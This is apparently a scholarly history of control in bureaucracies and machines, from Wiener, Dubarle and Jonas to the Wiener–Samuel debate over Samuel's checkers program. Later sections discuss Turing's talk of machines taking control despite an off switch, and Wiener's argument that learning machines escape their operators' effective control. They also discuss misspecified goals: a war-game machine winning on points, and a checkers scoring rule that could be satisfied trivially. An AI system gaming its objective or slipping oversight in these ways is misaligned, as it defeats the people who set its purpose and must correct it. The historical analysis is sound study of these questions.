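The history of forest fires gave some support to that worry. From 1935 the Service aimed to control every fire by ten o'clock on the morning after it was reported, and rangers pursued this aim energetically for decades. Ecologists later concluded that in many western forests, where light fires had been frequent, the policy let brush and dead wood build up and made later fires worse. Headquarters controlled its staff very well but had given them a flawed purpose. The manual, diaries and inspections could not have corrected that purpose, because they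 were all meant to ensure that rangers carried out the policy.

### How far such cases can be generalised

A case study can show that something is possible, and a single contrary case is enough to refute a claim about all organisations. *The Forest Ranger* refutes the idea that a scattered hierarchy must lose control of its members, at least over the period Kaufman observed. Selznick's book likewise refutes the assumption that an agency with a clear legal mandate will keep pursuing it. A close observer can also trace how one thing led to another, as Blau did from the statistics to the hidden job slips, a connection that a survey of hundreds of offices would have missed.

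These studies do not show how often bureaucracies abandon their founders' aims, so we cannot tell from them whether the Tennessee Valley Authority was typical. Merton's students looked for dysfunctions because he had taught them that these were the interesting part, and textbooks repeat their most striking cases. Nobody drew a random sample of government offices and counted how many had abandoned their original aims.

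The Tennessee Valley Authority and the Forest Service were both federal agencies working among local people with strong economic interests. The Authority handed its farm programme to an outside body that had its own members to please. The Forest Service used its own staff, whom it trained, inspected and moved around, and it kept to its policy. It is reasonable to suspect that these differences mattered, but the agencies also differed in age, task and how badly they needed support in Congress, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of all these differences. Still, the comparison makes it hard to believe that size, distance and written rules are enough by themselves to put an organisation beyond its leaders' control.

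## Wiener on machines and organisations as one problem, 1943–1954

Norbert Wiener came to the subject of control through work on gunnery. In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, he offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research. He and the engineer Julian Bigelow then set out to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a machine to calculate where an aircraft was about to be so that gunners could aim there.

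### Gunner, pilot and machine in one system

A shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target, so a gunner who aimed at the aircraft itself was sure to miss. Aiming ahead along its straight-line path also failed once the pilot began to dodge. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) explained why a dodging pilot was still partly predictable. A very sharp turn would make the pilot black out or break up the aircraft. Moving the controls changes the aircraft's acceleration, which takes time to alter its speed and then its position. A pilot under fire is also likely to do what he practised in training.

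In the theory behind the predictor, the forecast is a weighted sum of positions already recorded. If *x*(*t*) is the position now, the estimate for *T* seconds ahead is

*w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂*x*(*t* − 2) + …

with the weights that would have made the average squared error smallest on past flying. A gunner who assumes straight flight is in effect using *w*₀ = 1 + *T* and *w*₁ = −*T*, and ignoring everything earlier. A pilot who weaves from side to side calls for different weights, which the machine can work out from his track.

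The historian of science Peter Galison told Najafi, in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy*, that the machine started afresh on each run because data from one pilot predicted another poorly. It forecast remarkably well for a couple of seconds, but ten seconds was too far ahead. This is probably because a small mistake about when a pilot will turn matters little at first but soon ruins the forecast. A pilot who turns with a sideways acceleration equal to gravity is about 20 metres off his straight course after two seconds and nearly 500 metres off after ten. *The Birth of Cybernetics*, a scholarly introduction to the paper that came out of this work, calls the project unsuccessful but credits it with leading Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback.

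Wiener could not see or question the enemy pilot, so he treated pilot and aircraft together as a black box, a device whose behaviour one can study without knowing how it works inside. If the aircraft rocked from side to side, the cause might be the pilot, a design fault or the wind, but the calculation was the same in each case. He then treated the gunner on his own side the same way, who also took time to decide, move the controls and swing the gun. As Galison told Najafi, pilot and gunner became servomechanisms, devices that steer by feedback, within a single system.

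A gun that overcorrects swings in wider and wider arcs. Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness had the same effect on people. He immediately named purpose tremor, often caused by damage to the cerebellum, in which a patient reaching for a pencil overshoots and cannot stop the hand from swinging. In 1943 the three men published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which described purposeful action in animals and machines as the correction of errors on the way to a goal.

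The same analysis applies to machines and organisations because it concerns which messages reach which part of a system, how late they arrive, and how strongly the system responds, regardless of whether the parts are valves, nerves or clerks. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular account that he revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) held that giving an order to a machine is not essentially different from giving one to a person. In both cases control requires a message back to show that the order has arrived and had its effect. He also observed that orders generally lose coherence on the way and never gain any. Oliver Williamson later turned a similar idea into a model of the firm.

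One of Wiener's examples was a gun that responds late to its controls because its grease has frozen. A feedback device has to measure the lag and add an extra push. A head office that never learns what became of its instructions lacks this feedback. According to the historian Steve Heims's introduction to a later reprint, Wiener protested in the first edition of the book against organisations in which every order comes from above and no message returns. Wiener thought many fascists, businessmen and government officials regarded this as the ideal.

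The comparison shows which questions to ask about an organisation, but the answers may not be as good as an engineer's. The predictor could forecast a pilot's flight only about two seconds ahead, even though speed, fear and training left him far fewer choices than most officials and citizens have. Wiener recognised this limit, and he declined when the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to devote himself to the problems of society. He argued that good statistics need long runs under steady conditions, and that figures for steel production before and after the Bessemer process do not form one run. He also argued that social scientists disturb what they study, since an investigation of the stock market may upset the market.

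### Power and markets in *Cybernetics*

Wiener declined to build a science of society, but he wrote about how society failed. In the last chapter of the 1948 edition of *Cybernetics*, he attacked the belief that free competition is homeostatic, meaning that it steadies itself by negative feedback as a body steadies its temperature. He based the attack on the theory of games, which John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published in 1944. In that theory, every player is perfectly intelligent and ruthless, and the outcome is often unstable with three or more players.

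When three people divide 100 dollars by majority vote, no division is stable, because two of them can always get more by agreeing on a different one. If Ann and Bob agree to take 50 each, Carol, who gets nothing, can offer Bob 60 and keep 40. Ann can then offer Carol 50, and the bargaining can continue without end. Wiener saw the same pattern of coalition and betrayal in business cycles, in the alternation of dictatorship and revolution, and in "the wars which everyone loses".

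The game proves less than Wiener wanted. It has no stable outcome because nothing makes Bob keep his promise to Ann, whereas real traders have contracts, courts and reputations. Wiener gave no figures on prices or wars to show how often these fail. He admitted that real players are not all clever and ruthless, and that small communities regulate themselves rather well. People in a village have to go on living together, so a man who cheats his neighbours faces their disapproval until he reforms or leaves.

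Wiener argued that in a large society the powerful can escape that pressure through wealth, privacy and, above all, ownership of the press and radio. The cost of running a newspaper or station drives out the unprofitable ones and leaves the rest to the rich, and those that survive also attract people who want power. The means of communication that ought to carry society's feedback then serve those with most reason to distort it. He concluded that the state is "stupider than most of its components".

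This argument describes an outcome nobody chose, and it involves no machine. It appears in the book that founded cybernetics, so Wiener was writing about human conduct and machines at the same time.

His introduction to the book dealt with a more specific fear, that the new science would concentrate power. He asserted, without argument, that power by its nature ends up with the least scrupulous people. He thought scientists could not suppress the new techniques, because others would find them, and that abstaining would leave the field to the most irresponsible engineers. The best they could do was inform the public and confine their own work to subjects remote from war and exploitation, such as physiology. Some of his friends hoped that a better understanding of society would outweigh the harm, but in 1947 he called this "a very slight hope".

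Wiener had already refused to give a copy of one of his wartime papers to an aircraft company's researcher, who wanted it for work on guided missiles. In his reply, which the *Atlantic Monthly* printed in January 1947, he argued that the atomic bomb had shown that scientists who do such work end up giving unlimited power to the people they trust least. He conceded that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort.

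### The automatic factory and the letter to Reuther

Wiener thought the nearest danger was the factory without workers. In his description, a computer at the centre follows a program on tape. Photoelectric cells, thermometers and gauges send it readings on the state of the work, motors and clutches carry out its instructions, and further instruments send back the result of each operation so that the machine can correct itself. It also samples the product for faults and keeps most of the accounts. He expected a computer adequate for a factory to cost a few thousand dollars once manufacturers made them in moderate numbers. He thought car plants and wholesale grocers would use such machines, but the corner shop and the corner garage would not, because their work was too small in scale or too varied.

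Wiener called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept the same economic conditions. Just as the steam shovel had made it impossible to earn a living with a pick, he argued, computers that made routine decisions would leave people of ordinary ability with nothing to sell. He had taken this warning to officials of the American union federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations. They listened sympathetically but told him that union leaders knew about wages and shop-floor disputes and were unprepared for anything larger.

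He tried again on 13 August 1949, in a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers, now online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*. A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should go into automatic control. He knew what to recommend, a small, cheap computer with instruments attached, but he had turned the company down unconditionally. He thought his refusal would only delay matters, since the idea was obvious and others would soon propose it.

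Wiener therefore proposed to Reuther that the union either help produce the machines and put the profits into an organization for the benefit of labour, or try to have the ideas suppressed. He would support either policy and wanted no payment. If the union was not interested, he would have to look for an honest employer with liberal labour policies, but he admitted that he knew of none strong enough to keep control of the invention. He guessed that an unemployment crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war took workers out of the factories.

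These machines do exactly what their owners want. The workers lose control, and to some extent so does the inventor, whose own refusal changes nothing as long as others are free to accept. Wiener expected even the owners to suffer in the end. A depression worse than that of the 1930s might ruin the industries that had automated, but each industrialist could hope to take a quick profit and get out first.

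The forecast was wrong about the date. American unemployment in 1969, twenty years after the letter, was about 3.5 per cent. In comments on one of Wiener's papers in Samuel (1981), *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel noted that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined still did not fully exist. In another draft of these comments, Samuel attributed the delay to the difficulty of connecting computers to the physical world, and especially to how much even the simplest factory jobs depend on sight. Office work changed faster, though Wiener had doubted that machines could soon take over tasks such as filing and translation. This record shows that he underestimated how much skill an apparently routine job requires, but it does not refute his argument about competition with machines.

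Wiener kept repeating his warning. The *New York Times* commissioned an essay on "the machine age" from him in 1949 but never printed it. According to Monoskop's *Norbert Wiener*, it stayed in an archive until 2012. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, records that he met union leaders, managers and public officials to discuss rules that would limit the harm. After two large meetings with managers he was more hopeful, and he said so in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Heims found that the book's political criticism was also less blunt than in 1950, and pointed out that a publisher in the years of Senator McCarthy's campaign against suspected communists had good reason to prefer a philosophical book.

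### Dubarle's machine for governing

Dominique Dubarle (1907–1987) wrote the most searching early response to *Cybernetics*. He was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*. His review appeared in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, and its headline was a question about whether the world was moving towards a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the article both the first account of cybernetics and a dystopia that appeared at the birth of computing.

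Wiener quoted the article at length. Its argument runs as follows:

1. A machine could collect information about production, markets and average human psychology, and work out how a situation was most likely to develop.
2. Human affairs yield only probabilities, but so does the flight of an aircraft, and the anti-aircraft predictor had dealt with that.
3. Governing resembles a game in von Neumann's sense, although it has many players and incomplete rules. Chess-playing machines suggest that a machine can find a good move as well as make a forecast.
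4. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player at every level and the only one that coordinated all the others. It could then offer every other player a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation, without any violence from outside the game.

Dubarle did not expect this soon, partly because the machine would have to collect and process so much information quickly. That obstacle shrank within his lifetime. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* recounts that by 1980 the French official Louis Kalfon was warning in the same newspaper about computerised files on the population and the links between them.

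The other obstacle was that people respond to what happens in the game and so change its rules. Dubarle's example was the American presidential election of 1948, in which the Gallup Poll wrongly forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman. A forecast can still come true when people react to it. For example, a party might have 40 per cent support if nobody published a poll, and gain a fifth of a point for each percentage point a poll forecasts for it. A forecast of 50 per cent would then come true, because 40 plus a fifth of 50 is 50. But the pollster has to know how voters react, and Dubarle's point was that the reaction keeps changing because players learn from each result.

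Dubarle thought only two conditions could make such a system stable. Either the mass of players must be ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, perhaps by paralysing their awareness, or they must have enough good will to leave decisions to one or a few players with arbitrary privileges. Both conditions stop people from adjusting to the machine, because they either do not know what to react to or choose not to react. Either would make citizens predictable, much as the pilot's circumstances had made him predictable. Dubarle feared that the century would have to choose between endless turmoil and a world state beside which Thomas Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign of seventeenth-century political theory, was a pleasant joke.

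His argument does not show that these are the only choices. A government may predict some things well, such as next year's school enrolment, without being able to outplay its citizens in everything, and it may want less than complete stability. The argument is useful because it links prediction to freedom to respond. A state that relies on forecasts gains from keeping people uninformed or deferential, even if nobody in it set out to keep them that way.

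### Wiener's answer

Wiener replied that he did not fear Dubarle's machine as an independent ruler, because it was far too crude and had less than a thousandth of the purposive independent behaviour of a human being. He feared instead that a person or group might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that political leaders might govern without the machine, using techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if they had been designed mechanically.

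Wiener thought the second danger had already arrived. American agencies were applying the theory of games to military planning, and he believed that the Soviet Union was doing something similar that allowed for how tired the players would get. A kind of *machine à gouverner* was therefore at work on both sides of the Cold War. It consisted of a mechanical technique and a "machine-like group of men" who made policy with it.

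In his reply, Wiener claimed that the machine was too crude to rule, but that people might use it to dominate others. The first claim was a judgement about the equipment of the early 1950s, and better equipment could overturn it. The second does not depend on the machine being crude, and a better machine increases the danger.

Wiener's further reason for thinking people safe from the machine is less convincing. He held that the machine could dominate only a society in which the statistical differences between individuals had shrunk to nothing, because it could not yet allow for the great variety of human situations. But a life insurer can predict next year's deaths among a million very different customers. Dubarle's state needed regularity only across the population as a whole, which is possible even when individuals vary.

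Wiener was just as firm elsewhere in these years that machines had no will of their own. In a paper from about 1952, which Samuel quotes, he wrote that the dangers of the machine were "not those of an independent will" but those of our own stupidities and shortcomings in material form. Samuel found the paper level-headed, and thought Wiener was calm because he expected computers to remain far less complex than the brain. In the 1954 book, however, Wiener already warned that a machine that learns is in no way obliged to decide as its makers would, and by 1960 this had become his main concern.

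In 1954, however, Wiener still blamed the user. He cited Samuel Butler's conquering machines but advised readers to take them as a figure of speech, because Butler could not have understood how automata behave.

### Machines of flesh and blood

A machine that has no will can still do terrible harm if its orders are wrong. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes on a magic paw for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. A decision-making machine that cannot learn follows its orders just as literally, and letting it decide anything is dangerous unless people have first examined the principles on which it will act.

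Wiener then extended the point to organisations. When an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", he wrote, it matters little that they are flesh and blood, because anything used as part of a machine is part of that machine. He counted "bureaus and vast laboratories and armies and corporations" among these machines. He argued that people who entrust a decision to one of them, or to a machine of metal, will get the right answer only if they ask the right question.

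Max Weber had called bureaucracy a living machine decades earlier because he was struck by how hard it was to do without. Wiener complained instead that an organisation may faithfully carry out a bad instruction. The forest rangers in the previous section, who put out fires for decades because headquarters told them to, come close to what he had in mind.

Wiener's claim applies only to organisations that use people as parts and deny them their "full right as responsible human beings". Few organisations do this completely. The interviewers Peter Blau studied, who hid vacancies, and the inspectors, who did better work by breaking a rule, had aims of their own. An organisation can therefore go wrong, and correct its instructions, in ways that a machine without purposes cannot. Wiener's comparison covers failures caused by a wrong purpose but leaves out much of what sociologists had found.

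Wiener's remedy was what he called "know-what", the ability to decide which purposes to have, as distinct from know-how, the skill to achieve them. He told of a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano and turned out to be fascinated by the mechanism and uninterested in the music. Wiener thought this attitude fine in a schoolboy but alarming in people on whom a country's future depended. He agreed with Dubarle that the teams developing cybernetics should include anthropologists and philosophers.

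This helps where someone has the power to choose the purpose and chooses badly, as the engineer did. It helps less in the market that Wiener described in 1948. Each trader there knows what he wants, as does each government in an arms race, but together the traders or governments produce a result that none of them wanted. Better judgement by any one of them would not prevent it. Wiener saw both problems but never said clearly that they need different remedies.

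### Jonas on feedback and purpose

To treat people, guns and government offices as feedback systems, Wiener had to define purpose without reference to what anyone thinks or feels. The 1943 paper called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to something else. In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that this definition ruled nothing out. Under it, a purpose might be found in a clock that stops at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick that falls on a passer-by, or a roulette wheel with a weighted rim. Galison told Najafi that Wiener and a colleague accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful but classed it as passive, unlike active devices such as guided missiles. They also insisted that humans were no different from machines as objects of scientific enquiry.

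The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) made a deeper objection in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953), one that applies even to active devices that correct their own errors. Jonas distinguished serving a purpose from having one. A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launched it, and it makes no difference to the torpedo whether it hits the ship. An animal hunts because it needs food, and if it fails often enough it dies. Senses and muscles with feedback between them are therefore not enough to give a creature a purpose. It must also want something, and it can want things because its existence depends on what it does.

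Jonas applied the same criticism to Wiener's claim that communication holds a society together. He argued that the claim leaves out what the messages are about and why anyone should care about them, since even a perfectly efficient network might carry nothing worth knowing.

In 1954 Wiener called words such as "life", "purpose" and "soul" grossly inadequate to precise scientific thinking. He said that in comparing organisms with machines he meant only that both can hold back disorder for a time in one place, and he expressly denied that their physical, chemical and spiritual processes were the same. This limited comparison is enough for many practical questions. The captain of a ship pursued by a homing torpedo needs to know how the torpedo will respond when the ship turns, but doesn't need to know whether it has an inner life.

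Jonas's argument also depends on what it is like to have a purpose. In a draft paper on Jonas's critique, Sachs (2022) argues that biologists should use that argument very carefully or not at all, since they can explain purpose by how organisms are organised. Such an explanation could preserve the difference between an animal and a torpedo without appealing to experience.

Wiener and Jonas disagreed less about control than their dispute suggests. Jonas held that a machine only serves purposes, which implies that the people who set it going are responsible for what it does. Wiener had said much the same in his reply to Dubarle. Jonas's complaint about empty messages also resembles Wiener's complaint about know-how without know-what. Wiener could not determine from feedback theory which purposes were good, so he relied on a view of human life as the free development of each person's abilities.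 On Bynum's reading, he derived principles of freedom, equality and benevolence from that view.

The disagreement affects how one would investigate an organisation. By the 1943 definition, an observer could reasonably say that producing interviews had for a time become the purpose of Blau's employment office, whatever its legal purpose. Jonas would have replied that an office wants nothing, and that the observer must ask what the interviewers and their supervisors want. Wiener's approach is good at detecting that an organisation has drifted from its official aim, but an investigator has to ask the people in it, as Jonas would, to find out why it drifted and who might bring it back.

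## Can a machine outrun the person who programmed it? Wiener against Samuel, 1950–1965

A machine with no purposes of its own can still surprise the person who programmed it. Computers were doing so regularly by the 1950s, and the people who worked with them disagreed about how much this mattered. The disagreement became public in 1960, when the journal *Science* printed an article by Wiener and, four months later, a refutation by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener's main evidence was a program Samuel had written, which had learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could.

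### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

The usual argument that a machine cannot outrun its programmer is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical calculator that he never finished. Ada Lovelace translated an article about it in 1843 and added her own notes, now online as Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*. In Note G, which the booklet *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She did expect it to influence science indirectly. In a passage that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* quotes, she argued that mathematicians who rearranged their formulae to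 suit the engine would see their subject in a new light.

Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of general-purpose computers, replied to Lovelace in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". Turing (1950) agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she knew about, and that her remark left open whether some other machine might learn. He then considered a bolder version of her claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had predicted their behaviour hastily and got it wrong. He expected critics to reply that such surprises came from a creative act of his own and did the machine no credit. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. He thought the belief that machines cannot surprise anyone came from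 a mistaken assumption, common among mathematicians and philosophers, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

Turing had a small program running on the Manchester computer. It answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. A person with a copy of the instructions could in principle work out each answer by hand, but would take far longer.

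Turing's other reply concerned machines that learn. He proposed writing a simple program, like the mind of a child, and then teaching it. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He wrote that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He compared the machine's rules to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because a constitution can stay the same while the laws made under it change. Lovelace's remark therefore holds only for the rules that stay fixed.

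Turing went further in two radio talks. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he told listeners to a BBC discussion programme that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In *Can digital computers think?* (1951), Turing suggested that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger was remote, but that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

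Turing was partly teasing. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, and reassured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. A machine that thinks better than people needs some way to get its decisions carried out before it can take control, but he did not describe one in either talk. He also did not explain why the off switch he mentioned in one talk would fail in the scenario he described in the other.

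### How the checkers program worked

Samuel (1901–1990) wrote his first checkers program in 1952 for an early IBM computer, mostly in his spare time. By 1955 he had a version that learned, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. He explained how it worked in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959).

No computer can play checkers by following every possible game to its end. Samuel estimated that this would mean considering about 10⁴⁰ moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three moves every billionth of a second. His program instead looked at least three moves ahead, and further when there were captures to follow up, to a limit of 20. It scored each position it reached and worked backwards from the scores. If one move could lead to a score of 10 or −5, depending on the opponent's reply, the program counted that move as −5, because the opponent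 could be expected to choose the reply leading there. It therefore chose a move that could lead only to 1 or 2 instead.

The score was a weighted sum of features of the board. Suppose the only two features are the player's lead in pieces and the player's mobility, roughly the number of moves available. Move A wins a piece but loses a unit of mobility. Move B only gains a unit of mobility.

| Weight on pieces | Weight on mobility | Score of move A | Score of move B | Program plays |
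|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | B |

Changing one number is enough to make the program turn down a free piece. Besides the piece count, the real program used 16 such features at a time, which it drew from a list of 38 that Samuel had compiled. It chose the weights itself by comparing its early estimates with later ones. Suppose the program is level on pieces and one unit ahead in mobility, so that with a mobility weight of 1 it scores the position at 1. A move later it looks ahead again and finds that it is about to win a piece, which raises the score to 4. The first estimate was too low, and mobility had made it positive, so the weight on mobility should increase. The program kept a running record of such errors for each feature and used it to set the weights.

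The program practised by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. Samuel treated three losses as a sign that Alpha was on the wrong track, and the program then reset Alpha's largest weight to zero.

In the first series, Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. It played extremely poorly for seven games and then improved. Good amateurs who tried the program around the twentieth game agreed that it was "tricky but beatable", and by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player. But the learning was erratic. At least 20 different features carried the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, so what had counted in a player's favour now counted against. At an earlier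 stage, the program had compared scores calculated with old weights and scores calculated with new ones, and the weights had swung back and forth. Samuel likened this to the instability that a long delay causes in an electrical feedback loop. After he made the program slower to change its weights and bring in new features, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, drew six and lost four.

Samuel concluded that a computer can learn in eight or ten hours to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. This was not a very high standard. The program never learned to play the opening in a conventional way, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one king in a corner. Eight years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a much better version that still could not outplay the masters. According to his draft epilogue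 to the research, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), even non-masters eventually learned to lead the program into kinds of position that it played very badly. He called its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than evidence that his method had any great merit.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

Wiener gave his article first as a lecture in Chicago, in December 1959. He began with what he took to be the attitude of "the man in the street", who believes that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it, and concludes that people can always step in and change what it does. Wiener rejected all of this. His argument has four steps:

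1. A programmer who lets a machine learn no longer understands many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions.
2. People could perhaps work these out in the end, but the machine acts much faster than they can. They may understand what it did only long after it has finished.
3. People who want to prevent a disaster need information as well as a way to stop the machine. Wiener compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because the body sends no signals about its own position. The operators may have a perfectly good switch and not know, until too late, when to use it.
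4. So if a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable for anyone to interfere, people must make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's evidence for the first step was Samuel's checkers program. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play such machines could beat their programmer, and so escaped from his "completely effective control". He also thought they showed originality, in their tactics and even in the weights they gave to different parts of their strategy. Samuel's control was incomplete only in that he could not predict the program's moves. He could still stop a game, change how far ahead the program looked, or restore an earlier set of weights.

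Wiener's example for the later steps was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. It might bankrupt its owner with unsold stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A factory that made 1,000 bottles a day and sold 600 would have 72,000 left over if the owner noticed after 180 days, but only 4,000 if he noticed after 10. The unsold stock is the daily surplus multiplied by the delay, so a factory with ten times the surplus would accumulate the same 72,000 bottles in 18 days. An owner who speeds up the machinery therefore has to check the stock sooner to keep the same amount from going unsold.

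This factory learns nothing, and any clerk could understand why it acts as it does, so a wrong purpose and late information are enough to cause harm without the first step of the argument. There is also a remedy that Wiener passed over in the article. The owner could fit a device that halts production when the warehouse holds 5,000 bottles, which would take 12 or 13 days at 400 a day. The factory's purpose would still be wrong, but the error could never become very expensive. People do not have to specify a machine's purpose perfectly in advance if they can limit or undo its actions.

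Wiener thought war was the case in which they could do neither. He expected learning machines to help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to teach it would probably wipe out humanity first, and weapons would change in the meantime. It would have to train on war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

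The machine's training would make this worse. Suppose a war game gives ten points for each enemy base destroyed and takes off one point for each city lost. A weak player may overlook a plan that destroys three bases and loses twenty cities, but a strong one will find it, because it scores a net ten points. As the machine plays better, its results follow the written rules more closely, which exposes any difference between those rules and what their writers meant.

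Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. He held that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that nobody can be completely both. He imagined that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have dominated less intelligent masters. As machines became more capable, he wrote, the catastrophe that Butler had foreseen came "nearer and nearer".

Wiener's comparison with the Greek slave fits the rest of his argument badly. The slave had wishes of his own and could guide his master towards them, but nothing in Wiener's four steps requires a machine to have wishes, and the bottle factory does harm by being entirely subservient. The comparison does fit a different danger, that a master who cannot judge the advice he gets may end up following all of it. Max Weber had described ministers in that position, dependent on officials who knew more than they did.

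Machines had only recently moved from fixed rules of play to rules that improved with practice, and Wiener expected the human brain to keep its advantage at some higher level for a long time. But he saw no definite limit to how far machines might advance. Some of his friends thought that a machine would play master chess in 10 to 25 years. He did not commit himself, but their forecast was about right, since the American chess computer Belle reached a master's rating in 1983.

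At the end of the article, Wiener considered the reverse case, in which the human is faster than the system he belongs to. He argued that science develops so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in a person's life, and that an individual scientist sees too little of the process to know whether it serves the ends he cares about. Two controllers working at very different speeds have trouble coordinating, whichever is slower. He concluded that scientists should not assume that it is always better to use new powers as fast as possible.

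### Samuel's refutation

According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers presented Wiener as a new and better-educated Samuel Butler and also reported IBM's reply. Samuel's article appeared on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, is not magical and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in.

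Samuel granted that a machine may seem to have intentions, but he argued that these are either the programmer's intentions or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from those by rules the programmer also supplied. In his view, a machine can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's.

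Samuel's own paper contains a good argument for this view, because it shows that learning never changed the program's goal. He let the program set nearly all the weights, but he fixed the one on pieces himself because it defined the program's task. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and it would have become better at losing with practice.

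### Following a program and doing what the programmer foresaw

Samuel was right that his program only ever did what its instructions determined, but it doesn't follow that he knew what they determined. Any computer in working order follows its program, though whether it does what its programmer foresaw depends on how much of the program's operation the programmer has had the time and ability to trace. In the same way, anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic has in a sense accepted every digit of the square root of 2, and still has to calculate to find the hundredth digit.

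Samuel's paper shows that he did not know the right weights, or in some cases even whether a feature helped or harmed a player, so he had the program find out. One useful feature, a measure of how far the pieces lay from a diagonal of the board, had little to do with ordinary checkers lore, and he had found such features more or less by accident. Wiener had the stronger argument on this point, because what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions" included much that no human being had intended.

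But Wiener exaggerated how hard it is to see what a machine has learned. Samuel's program frequently printed its leading features and how strongly each had correlated with its errors, so he could see on one sheet of paper how it was currently judging positions. He could not predict its next move from this, because the move depended on thousands of positions the program examined first. But someone who can read a machine's general policy may notice that something is wrong with it, even without predicting particular decisions. This helps less as the list gets longer, since a programmer can think about 16 weights but probably can't make much of 16,000.

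Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also too narrow. Turing had already distinguished errors of functioning, when a part fails, from errors of conclusion, when the machine works as designed but gives a wrong answer. A programming mistake fits neither of Samuel's categories, because the machine is working perfectly but nobody intended the result. During part of the second series of games, his own programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights, which spoiled the comparison with the first series.

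In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a flaw in the idea of making early scores agree with later ones. A program could satisfy that test perfectly by scoring every position as the number of squares on the board. Because that number never changes, the scores would always agree, and the program would learn nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing it to count pieces. The footnote supports Wiener because it describes a machine that meets a formal criterion without serving its purpose. It also supports Samuel's confidence, since the programmer saw the problem and fixed it.

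He could do so because checkers is an easy case. The rules define exactly who has won, and Samuel could safely watch the program play hundreds of moves until he was sure that its play was aimed at winning. The owner of a bottle factory has a vaguer aim and loses money on each mistake, while a general has a vaguer aim still and may not get a second attempt.

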